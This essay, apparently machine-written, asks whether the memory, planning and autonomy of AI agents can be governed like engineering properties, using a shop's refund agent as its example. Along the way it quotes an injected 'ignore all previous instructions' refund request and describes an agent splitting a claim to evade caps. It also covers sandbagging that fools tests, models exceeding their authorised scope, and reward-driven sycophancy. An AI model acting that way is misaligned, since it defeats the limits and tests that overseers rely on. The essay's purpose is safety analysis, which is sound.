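# Governing AI capabilities as engineering properties: can memory, planning and autonomous action be specified, tested and controlled?

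## The argument for treating capabilities as engineering properties

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint or fixing a bug in a program. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can look things up in company records, keep notes from one task to the next, plan its own steps and change things outside the conversation. Some researchers, companies and public bodies hold that memory, planning and autonomous action are products of design, much as a car's braking distance is, so an organisation can write requirements for them, test them and keep them within limits. The comparison works well for much of an agent, which is ordinary software, and the difficulties come mostly from the neural network inside it.

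### A refund agent and its parts

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, repeatedly uses the example of an online shop whose customer-service agent can pay refunds. The agent's model is the trained neural network alone, including its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay a refund on its own. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the ordinary software around the model that turns its text into actions. It contains the written instructions that accompany every request to the model and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. It also connects the model to tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as one that looks up an order and another that pays a refund. A memory store keeps notes about customers after a conversation ends. Permissions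 are the rules that determine which requested actions the software will carry out.

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The scaffold combines the instructions, her message and any stored notes about her, and sends the text to the model. The model returns a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the look-up and adds the result to the text. On the next pass, the model returns a request for a $40 refund, and the software checks it against the permissions and issues the refund. The loop continues until the model returns a reply without a tool request, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns. The shop's programmers wrote the loop, the tools and the checks, but the model determined the order of the steps.

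Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent along similar lines, into model, harness, tools and the environment it runs in, and describes each as "both a source of capability and a potential point of oversight". Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes eight layers, from the choice of model to the means for a person to interrupt a run, and lists what a designer or overseer can set at each, such as the maximum number of loops, what a password gives access to, or how long records are kept. Lists like this explain much of the engineering view's appeal, since a programmer can write down most of the entries and a tester can check them.

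### What engineers do with a load limit

Engineers have a settled routine for a property such as the load a bridge bears. According to *Bridge Load Rating and Posting*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, an engineer designs the structural elements for the bridge's expected use before construction. Inspectors then examine the bridge every two years for damage that might have reduced its capacity. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines two further steps. Load rating calculates the safe load from the bridge plans and inspection measurements, and load posting states the maximum on a roadside sign.

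The bridge therefore has a requirement, a test, and a way to keep traffic within the limit the test establishes. The requirement has to be a specification in the strict sense, meaning a written demand precise enough for a test to show whether the product meets it. A demand for "a strong bridge" is too vague to test in this way.

The engineer can work out much of the bridge's capacity from the plans, before any lorry has crossed. An owner who finds corrosion can lower the limit on the sign the same day, without changing the steel. The refund agent has an easy counterpart to the sign, a cap on the amount that the refund tool will pay, but it has no good counterpart to the plans.

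### The argument in four steps

The case for carrying this routine over to agents runs as follows.

1. Memory, planning and autonomous action depend on design choices.
2. Designers can specify and control whatever depends on their choices.
3. Control requires measurement, and testers can measure these properties.
4. Organisations should therefore govern memory, planning and autonomous action by specification, test and control.

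Two researchers at Stanford's centre for legal informatics made this argument in May 2026. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour in AI systems as "design-contingent", meaning that it depends on designers' choices and is not inherent to the systems. They argue that such behaviour is therefore "controllable, but only if measurable", and propose a scoring scheme for it called the Functional Intentionality Test.

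Their version differs subtly from the numbered one because it treats the persistence of memory, the depth of planning and the freedom to use tools as adjustable settings, and sustained pursuit of a goal as what those settings produce. A designer controls a setting more or less by definition. The shop can decide to keep customer notes for thirty days, and nobody will dispute that it has done so. A capability, however, is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions, such as what the agent can reliably do with thirty days of notes. The argument is close to trivial for settings, but it needs evidence for capabilities.

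The argument must also show that capabilities should be treated as engineering properties, not only that they can be. Chiappetta and Mahari give a legal reason. As agents take longer chains of actions that no person specified, they may cause harm for which the developer lacked the required intent and the user was too far removed from the decision, while the system itself cannot bear a legal duty. A shop that has set and tested a refund limit has at least made a decision that somebody can answer for.

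### Four kinds of control

"Control" in the second premise covers four rather different things that the shop might do.

A company deploying a customer service agent can leave out a component, such as the refund tool. The agent can then still explain the refund policy and pass the customer on to a colleague, but no customer message can make it issue a payment, provided that no other tool reaches the payment system. The company can also have an ability trained out of the model. A general-purpose model can often write working database commands, which a refund agent does not need and a hostile customer might exploit. Further training could in principle make the model bad at writing them, though this will usually be a job for the company that trained it. The deploying company can instead keep the refund tool but restrict its use, with code that rejects any amount above $500 and any order that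 belongs to someone other than the logged-in customer. It can also require a member of staff to approve refunds between $100 and $500.

OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown. It also suggests that builders rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake. Anthropic's products let a user mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. For example, a user can let the agent read a calendar but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

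Leaving out a component or training out an ability changes what the agent can do. A restriction or an approval step only limits what the agent is allowed to do, so the ability is available again as soon as somebody loosens the rule. An instruction forbidding refunds above $500 is weaker than any of these measures because it works only when the model follows it. OpenAI's guide illustrates the problem with a customer message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. Training can strengthen habits such as following instructions without removing any ability. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing to ask.

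### Where each premise could fail

The claim that these capabilities depend on design has good experimental support. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark's own scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

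OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same level of reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction.

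Puzzle games are a narrow test. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 60 longer tasks, including sorting papers, scheduling meetings by email and writing code, and found that changing only the scaffold could move a model's score by up to 18 points. Within a single scaffold, the models' scores ranged from 19.3% to 62.2%, a spread of 43 points. "Design choices" therefore covers both the shop's choices about the scaffold and the developer's earlier choices about training. The first premise is true of the two together. A shop that rents its model controls only the scaffold and the choice of model.

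The step from "depends on design" to "designers can specify and control it" is much weaker, partly because a property can depend on design without the designer being able to predict it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol and uses both memory settings in its own products, yet the low scores puzzled its staff until they read the model's attempts. The effects of training are even harder to predict than those of settings. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats a remark by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, that systems like Claude are "grown more than they are built", meaning that researchers set the conditions but cannot always predict which capabilities will emerge, so the agent has no equivalent of the bridge plans.

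Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, adds a difficulty that would remain even if training were better understood. Engineers can inspect a fixed program's response to each situation before release, however complicated the program, but an agent generates its course of action while it runs. The steps for the broken kettle did not exist until the customer's message arrived, so before release the shop can only examine the system that generates plans and sample its output.

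Designers also can't always change one property without affecting others. The two settings in OpenAI's experiment concerned memory, but when its reasoning was retained, the model also thought for less time before each move, learned better over the course of a game and followed more coherent strategies, which most people would class as planning. ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that the effect of reasoning effort can depend heavily on memory. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% when the model had only its own notes, but from 98.0% to 98.6% when its reasoning was preserved.

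Chiappetta and Mahari are more hopeful that capabilities can be adjusted separately. One of the "stop gaps" they suggest is limiting planning depth to reduce foresight. This seems risky for the shop, since an agent that looks fewer steps ahead will presumably foresee fewer of the bad consequences of its own refunds.

Leaving out a component can also fail to remove the capability it provides. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in another scaffold with a sandbox, an isolated space where it could run code, the model wrote search algorithms, planners and persistent notes for its own use. A developer that omits the memory store but lets the model run code and save files may still have given it memory.

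The second premise holds only as a claim about the power to set bounds. Foster grants that any agent is limited by its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power. The $500 cap is in the payment code and applies whatever plan the model produces, so the shop can rely on it without predicting the plan. But the shop also has to consider combinations of refunds, because a cap on each refund, with approval required from $100, would not stop twenty $90 refunds to the same account.

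The third premise is slightly too strong in making measurement a condition of all control. A shop that leaves out the refund tool doesn't need to measure how well the model judges refund claims. It only has to check that there is no other route to the payment system. But to set an approval threshold, the shop has to measure how often the agent gets smaller claims wrong, because whether staff should see claims from $100 or from $300 depends on that error rate.

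The argument depends on testers being able to measure these properties, which is still uncertain. Chiappetta and Mahari describe their own test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated. They leave open whether human raters would agree on the scores, and they warn that a system might show one pattern under evaluation and another in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent measures, nonetheless includes the test. Anthropic reports that the field has no rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents signal uncertainty or how well they resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The refund agent needs both qualities because it reads messages from strangers.

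Even a sound measurement applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. Both 13.3% and 38.3% are correct scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu concludes that evaluations should test the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and loop, and on this evidence he is right. A shop that relies on a score from the model developer's announcement is using a result for someone else's scaffold.

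A modest version of the conclusion can hold even if the premises are only partly true. Singapore's government has published guidance close to this version. In the ministry announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI asks organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. IMDA, the agency that developed the framework, suggests setting these limits at the planning stage. An organisation can follow most of this advice even if it can't predict what the model will do.

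The bridge routine is a poor guide to later inspections, because bridge inspectors look for lost strength, while the shop has to look for new abilities in the model. Anthropic points out that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go stale as models improve. If the old model never split a large claim into small ones, the lack of a daily total did no harm. A model that plans better might split the claim, and the same scaffold, with the same tested cap, may not stop it.

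## What a capability is, and how it differs from performance, propensity and permission

Suppose the shop swaps its model for a newer one and wants to know whether the agent could now turn an $1,800 claim into twenty $90 refunds. That is a question about capability. Whether the agent would do so when an angry customer presses for the money is a question about propensity, which means what a system tends to do when circumstances or incentives favor it. Whether the payment software would pay the refunds is a question of permission. The shop's records show only performance. A month without split claims could mean that the agent can't split them, that it can but doesn't, or that no customer had a reason to ask.

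### Success if the model tried

So far, a capability has meant reliable success if the system tried. This matches a definition that the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted from an old analysis of human abilities in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They apply it to the model in a narrow sense, as the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. The prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores and any filters on the output count as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

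On this account, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, which requires no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when a tester asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, however, it will presumably answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well, so its correct answer to the original sum is no evidence that it can add. The tester discards outputs that fail the test and judges the model on the rest.

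The shop could use the same method. If the agent really applies the refund policy, moving the purchase date outside the return period should change its decision, and changing the customer's name should not.

The test has limits, some of which its inventors point out. In translation, any change to the input may change the correct output, so the tester has no irrelevant detail to vary. The same behaviour can also have more than one explanation. A model whose totals were always one too high would answer 58 to the original sum and 59 to the altered one, however the tester worded them. The test would classify it as trying to add and failing, even if it had worked out the right total and then deliberately changed it, so the test is a weak defence against deliberate underperformance. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

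The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picked every token at random would eventually produce the right answer to any question, but it would be odd to say it could answer questions. How often a model must succeed is harder to settle. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how training affects reasoning, counts a task as one the model can do if its probability of success under a limited computing budget is above a minimum, written δ.

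No single value of δ suits every purpose. An agent that decides 99% of refund claims correctly makes ten mistakes in a thousand, which may be too many for the shop. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts, which may be enough for an attacker. Harding and Sharadin also allow that a single success may be cause for concern when the ability is harmful, such as producing hate speech.

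A model can often succeed on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance fell. GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect questions that it had largely memorised. In both cases, researchers needed new examples to distinguish the ability from shortcuts or memorisation.

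Since one favourable set of conditions is enough, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Even after fifty prompts have failed, a tester can't rule out that another would work. Harding and Sharadin therefore describe a narrower, deployment-specific ability. To test for it, the shop would hold fixed everything its customers can't change and vary only their messages and orders. This leaves far fewer conditions to test, but the result would not carry over to another product built on the same model.

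### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions of this sort. They express a disposition as a probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, π the features of the context, and θ the properties of the system. For the glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow, and θ covers the material. A tester holds the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. The tester doesn't need to know why the glass breaks or what happens inside the network.

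Capabilities and propensities depend on different parts of the context. The probability of success at a task varies with the task's demands, such as the number of items in an order or exceptions in the refund policy, while a propensity varies with incentives. The refund agent might, for instance, bend the policy more often when a customer threatens a bad review, or when something in the text suggests that nobody checks its decisions.

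Measuring either one takes three steps. The tester proposes which features of the context affect the behaviour, finds a way to measure those features independently of the system's results, and then varies them to map how the probability of the behaviour changes. In a fuller version, the tester first states exactly which system is under test.

To measure arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues would vary the number of steps in a calculation, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying, all of which a tester can establish before giving a model the problem. Suppose a model gets 98% of three-step problems right, 95% of six-step problems and 40% of nine-step problems. Its average of 78% doesn't show the sharp fall somewhere after six steps. If δ is 90%, the model can do the six-step problems but not the nine-step ones. The curve therefore gives the yes-or-no answer that Harding and Sharadin's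 definition requires, and also shows somebody choosing a model for bookkeeping where its accuracy starts to fall sharply.

Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. The tester would vary how well a user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring, then count how often the model gives procedural advice it is supposed to withhold. But a model could lie while refusing to give the advice, or be candid while giving it, so the test would measure obedience to a rule rather than honesty. It therefore has a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

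Propensities also seem to need a differently shaped curve. More skill at arithmetic is rarely a fault, but a refund agent can be too cautious or too bold. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensity measurement is crude because it lacks a formal model, and develops one that includes a standard model of capability as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test items for measuring propensities. It notes that earlier research covered only four, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one doesn't know about. Its method uses standing instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then compares each response with an interval with lower and upper bounds. If instructions can shift a propensity, a measured value describes the combination of the model and its instructions.

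Demands and incentives are also harder to separate in practice than the theory suggests. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Exceeding that authority is a propensity, but in this test the pressure to do it comes from the task's difficulty, because it may be the only way to finish the task. A stronger model might stay within its authority partly because fewer tasks are impossible for it. A tester would have to match tasks by how hard they are for each model, and also vary the incentives, to tell a change in propensity from a change in skill.

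### The case against averages

The same argument counts against most published scores. Voudouris and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers 62.5% of the 12,500 competition problems in MATH. They compare this score to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including whether a piece of chocolate melts and whether a hand flinches. If five of the eight react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually give a higher figure, but a different set of indicators would give a different figure for the same cup.

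They also complain that a score often doesn't show what was tested, because it reflects the prompts, filters and tools as well as the model. In an uplift test, where people attempt something dangerous with an AI system's help, the outcome may depend more on the people than on the system. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks that they cite found that nearly half tested something whose definition was contested or missing, and that fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support a comparison. A benchmark with human-written answers also can't measure abilities beyond those of the people who wrote them.

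Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each test-taker. Voudouris and colleagues object to the way AI researchers usually apply it. Both estimates come from the same table of right and wrong answers, so a question counts as difficult only because many systems failed it. Two questions can receive the same difficulty for different reasons, and the estimate doesn't show how to write another question that is equally hard. The estimates also shift when researchers add stronger systems to the table, although a model's ability can't depend on which other models were tested. The objection doesn't apply where a theory predicts difficulty in advance, as some theories of human working memory do.

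This criticism is convincing against anyone who treats 62.5% as an amount of mathematical ability. It is much weaker against a shop that runs its agent on 500 past claims, because the shop wants the error rate on its usual mix of claims, and an average over a fair sample estimates that rate. The average stops being useful when the mix changes, for example when fraudsters discover the agent, and a curve would then be worth the extra work. So far, Voudouris and colleagues offer toy illustrations of such curves, and they concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model.

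### The actions a deployed agent can take

Engineers and managers also use "capability" in a more concrete sense. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework from Singapore by Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it can access. They prefer listing actions to listing tools, because many search services support the same action and a single connection to a code repository supports many different actions.

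*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically, defining the set of actions available to an agent as the union of three sets: tool calls, messages to people or other agents, and text. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from that set. Removing the refund tool deletes one item from the set of tool calls but doesn't change the model's weights or its skill in judging whether a claim is valid. The agent can still write out the correct decision for a colleague to act on, or message another agent that has the payment tool.

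A shop that confuses the two meanings can make an expensive mistake. Suppose a manager removes the refund tool and records that the agent has "lost the capability to handle refunds", so nobody tests how well it judges them. Six months later, a colleague connects a general payment tool for another purpose. The agent can immediately handle refunds again, but its judgement is still untested. The opposite mistake is to read that a new model is "more capable" and assume that the agent can now do more with the payment system, when its permissions haven't changed.

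The two meanings often appear side by side. Khoo and colleagues list code execution and business transactions as capabilities, which an organisation can withdraw by cutting off access, but they also list planning, which it can't withdraw that way. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 publications and found that the newer agents trailed an earlier baseline by 39 percentage points in negotiation. The survey counts the skills that publications report a system using, so the gap may mean only that few factories have asked their new agents to negotiate, not that language models negotiate badly.

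Using separate words avoids much of this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider propensities and "affordances" (what a system's surroundings enable it to do) as well as capabilities. For a deployed agent, many affordances come under permission. Even then, it can be unclear whether a capability belongs to the model or to the whole system.

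### Model or whole system: some hard cases

A model may be able to do a task but decline to do it. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, which makes the models more likely to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries a task, and that the model still succeeds about as often when it does try. As evidence, they point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that certain prompts get around it.

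*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a harmless parallel. It looks at solutions with no ordinary cause, such as supernatural ones, in stories and problem-solving tasks. When researchers explicitly asked three models for such solutions, each model produced them in 80–87% of trials. The check was exploratory, with only 30 trials per model, but it is enough to show that a model can leave out content it is able to write.

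A model that refused under every possible prompt would be a harder case. Harding and Sharadin think most people would say the ability was gone, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They can repair the definition by also requiring that some action within the model's practical reach would lead to success.

Refusal can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model released with different levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the previous version, Fable 5, passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which could not complete them. When the safeguard caught such a request, the product couldn't help, although the model inside it might have been able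 to. Harding and Sharadin would say that the safeguard masks the model's ability. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, where the glass can still break if someone shakes the box hard enough.

When a model succeeds only with a better prompt, the ability is usually still the model's own. Worked examples in a prompt can make a model attempt the intended task, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does. Harding and Sharadin's account treats both as merely better background conditions. One exception is a prompt that contains the answer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from assistance, meaning a change in the input that reduces the work a task needs or improves the result. A tester can check for excessive assistance by changing the question but keeping the rest of the prompt,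 since a model that merely repeats a supplied answer will get the new question wrong.

Memory settings are harder to classify. In one of the puzzle games described earlier, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the opening level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI changed how the scaffold handled memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the scaffold that preserves reasoning, even with reasoning effort set to none. This was far above the model's best result when it had only its own notes.

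Harding and Sharadin treat whatever testers vary as background, and whatever stays fixed across all tests as part of the model. By that rule, Astra itself can solve nearly all the games, and an agent that keeps only its own notes can solve fewer. Comparisons between models are misleading when the scaffold changes without disclosure. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different scaffolds. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

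If a shop gives its model a calculator, the resulting agent can multiply ten-digit numbers even though the model's weights haven't changed. This raises the question of whether the ability belongs to the model or to the agent. Voudouris and colleagues treat a model with tools as a different system from the model alone. That is more sensible here than counting the calculator as a background condition, as Harding and Sharadin could, because then almost anything a tool does would become an ability of the model. On Voudouris and colleagues' view, the agent can multiply, and the model contributes by calling the calculator when it is needed, entering the right numbers and using the result properly.

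Some tools let an agent take a new action without adding a skill. The refund tool, for example, lets the agent act on a judgement that the model could already make in writing. A tester can check this by running the same cases with and without the tool. If the written decisions are equally good without it, the tool has added only a permitted action.

Some abilities, such as designing a working virus, are too dangerous to test directly. Voudouris and colleagues propose testing harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous one, measuring how success changes with difficulty, and extrapolating to the tasks that can't be tested. They compare this to estimating a material's strength without pulling it apart. But engineers have a theory of how steel behaves under load, and nobody has established which features a harmless chemistry problem must share with a dangerous one for the results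 to carry over. Success may also change sharply at some point beyond the tested range, which would make a smooth extrapolation wrong. The developer has to study both the finished product and the model without its filters, because anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filters.

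## Specification: what can be required in advance

Once the shop knows whether a worry is about what the agent can do, tends to do or is allowed to do, somebody has to write the requirement. The requirement can name a function the agent must perform, such as finding the order before answering a refund claim. It can set a limit, such as never paying out more than $500 on one order. Or it can set the conditions in which the agent may work, such as only with logged-in customers and orders from the past ninety days.

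### Functions, limits and operating conditions

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, pairs a function with a limit for an automated car. The car must move into the correct lane for an approaching turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The function alone would not make the car safe, because it could always reach the correct lane by cutting in front of lorries. Khlaaf argues that AI developers tend to equate safety with a system doing what they intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the intention itself might cause. For example, an agent could fulfil the shop's intention to pay refunds quickly while paying fraudsters.

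In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a driving system or feature "is specifically designed to function". The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

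Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If engineers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within its conditions, they may have to narrow those conditions. Doing so is useful because it can make a requirement easier to meet without improving the vehicle.

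Even a narrow domain contains more situations than anybody can list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the design, which is already ambitious. Experts usually define the domain by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that this gets harder as systems become more complex, and proposes deriving the domain from data instead. The shop could similarly use its old support tickets to find out which claims customers bring. The tickets would not show which of those claims the agent can safely handle, so a person would still have to set the limits of the domain.

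A general-purpose model has no such boundary. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), automated systems at levels 3 to 5 perform the whole driving task. *Specification for operational design domain*, a standard for describing operating conditions, applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, because a level 5 vehicle can operate everywhere. A model that its developer sells for any task involving text is closer to level 5. Khlaaf considers the risks of such a model intractable to evaluate in general because it has too many possible uses, and proposes assessing it for one selected application at a time. Part of the specification then becomes the shop's job, because only the shop knows what it will use the model for.

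*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents and adds authorisation and privacy to the physical conditions. A robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor but be barred from it at certain hours by hospital policy. Every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses outside it. The refund agent's error rate on household orders, for example, could not be relied on for a wholesale order.

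Ordinary code can check the date of an order or whether a customer has logged in, but it can't reliably tell whether a message contains a legal threat. The shop would have to use a model to detect threats, and that model would make mistakes of its own.

### Requirements that allow for error

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) set out quality characteristics for AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059. The standard keeps "functional correctness", meaning correct results with the needed precision, from ISO's general software standard. But it adds a warning that AI systems, especially those using machine learning, don't usually give correct results in all circumstances, so engineers should expect some errors and measure their rate carefully.

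In ordinary software, one output that violates the specification is a bug. A learned model will make occasional mistakes, so in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2023), Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues propose measuring its failure rate on each narrow requirement, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs. They call such a requirement a "capability", although it describes what people expect of a model rather than what it can do.

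Narrow requirements can also be more informative than an overall score. Yang and colleagues trained 100 models that were about equally accurate at judging whether reviews of home and kitchen products were positive. They then tested eight narrower skills, such as handling negation. The results significantly improved predictions of how well each model would do in five of ten other product categories.

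The shop could replace "decides claims correctly" with "gets at most 2% of ordinary claims wrong, and at most 4% of claims involving partial returns". ISO offers a vocabulary and a checklist, but no such numbers, and some entries are easier to turn into specifications than others. "Intervenability" is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. The shop could require that staff be able to stop a pending payment within ten seconds. "Robustness" is the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances". No finite test can establish that, so a usable requirement has to name the circumstances.

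ISO also lists "functional adaptability", the ability to learn from data or earlier actions, and warns that more of it isn't always better, because a system may reinforce its own doubtful decisions. This risk matters especially for an agent that keeps notes about customers. ISO has drafted a second edition, and *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European draft, adds environmental sustainability to the list.

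### Installed and learned capabilities

Engineers can add some capabilities by adding a part. For example, connecting an order database to the refund agent lets it look up purchases. The engineer can specify which records the database returns, how fast and to whom, then test it like any other software. Other capabilities come from training, such as judging from a photograph whether a kettle is broken or just dirty. No programmer writes the rules for that judgment. Most useful functions need both kinds of capability, because even a perfect database doesn't help if the model looks up the wrong order.

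A developer can influence what training produces in several ways, but none is as precise as adding a database. The developer can choose the data, down to the individual file, but not what the model learns from it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on pictures taken on sunny days. It would not respond correctly in other weather, a weakness nobody would have specified.

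Developers can target a skill more directly through training tasks. They can set mathematics problems with known answers, or programming problems where a computer checks the code, and reinforce successful attempts. In *CAPE*, a proposal for training models to meet explicit requirements, Ball (2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer while breaking rules about format or safety. He also reports an unresolved dispute over whether such training creates reasoning or amplifies reasoning the model already had. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes before any such training.

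Training adjusts a model to increase a number called the reward. The developer can define the reward exactly, but training may increase it in ways the developer didn't want. Ball cites research on PPO, a common training algorithm, in which the penalty for a wrong answer is spread over the answer's length. A longer wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token, and the model becomes wordier. Rewards based on human preferences add another uncertainty, because raters disagree on 30–50% of subtle comparisons.

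Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. They can cover almost anything, including tact, but a person or a model has to interpret them. Ball found that different models agreed 67% of the time when criticising answers using written principles, and 99.7% of the time when applying rules written as code.

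These methods can also conflict. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals, which had changed the reward but not the specification.

### Abilities that nobody specified

If training can produce abilities that no developer asked for, a list of requirements written beforehand will be incomplete. In 2022, Wei and colleagues documented what they called emergent abilities, which appeared suddenly as models grew. Smaller models all performed about equally badly, so their results could not be used to predict how a larger one would perform.

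Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had produced the jumps. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Counting only complete answers therefore shows a sudden jump even when accuracy on each digit improves steadily. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) lists several later studies that also predicted large models' abilities from small ones.

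The reply is more useful to a forecaster than to the shop. A refund of $98 instead of $18 has one of two digits right and is still wrong, so the shop needs the strict metric, and the jump on that metric is real. But a developer who tracks the smoother metric may get some warning of the jump.

How much warning is still uncertain. Developers can predict quite well how training will reduce a model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next token. The usual formula is:

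L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to smaller training runs. A developer can therefore estimate the loss before paying for the full run. Predicting performance on a particular task from the loss is difficult, because performance changes with scale in different ways on different tasks.

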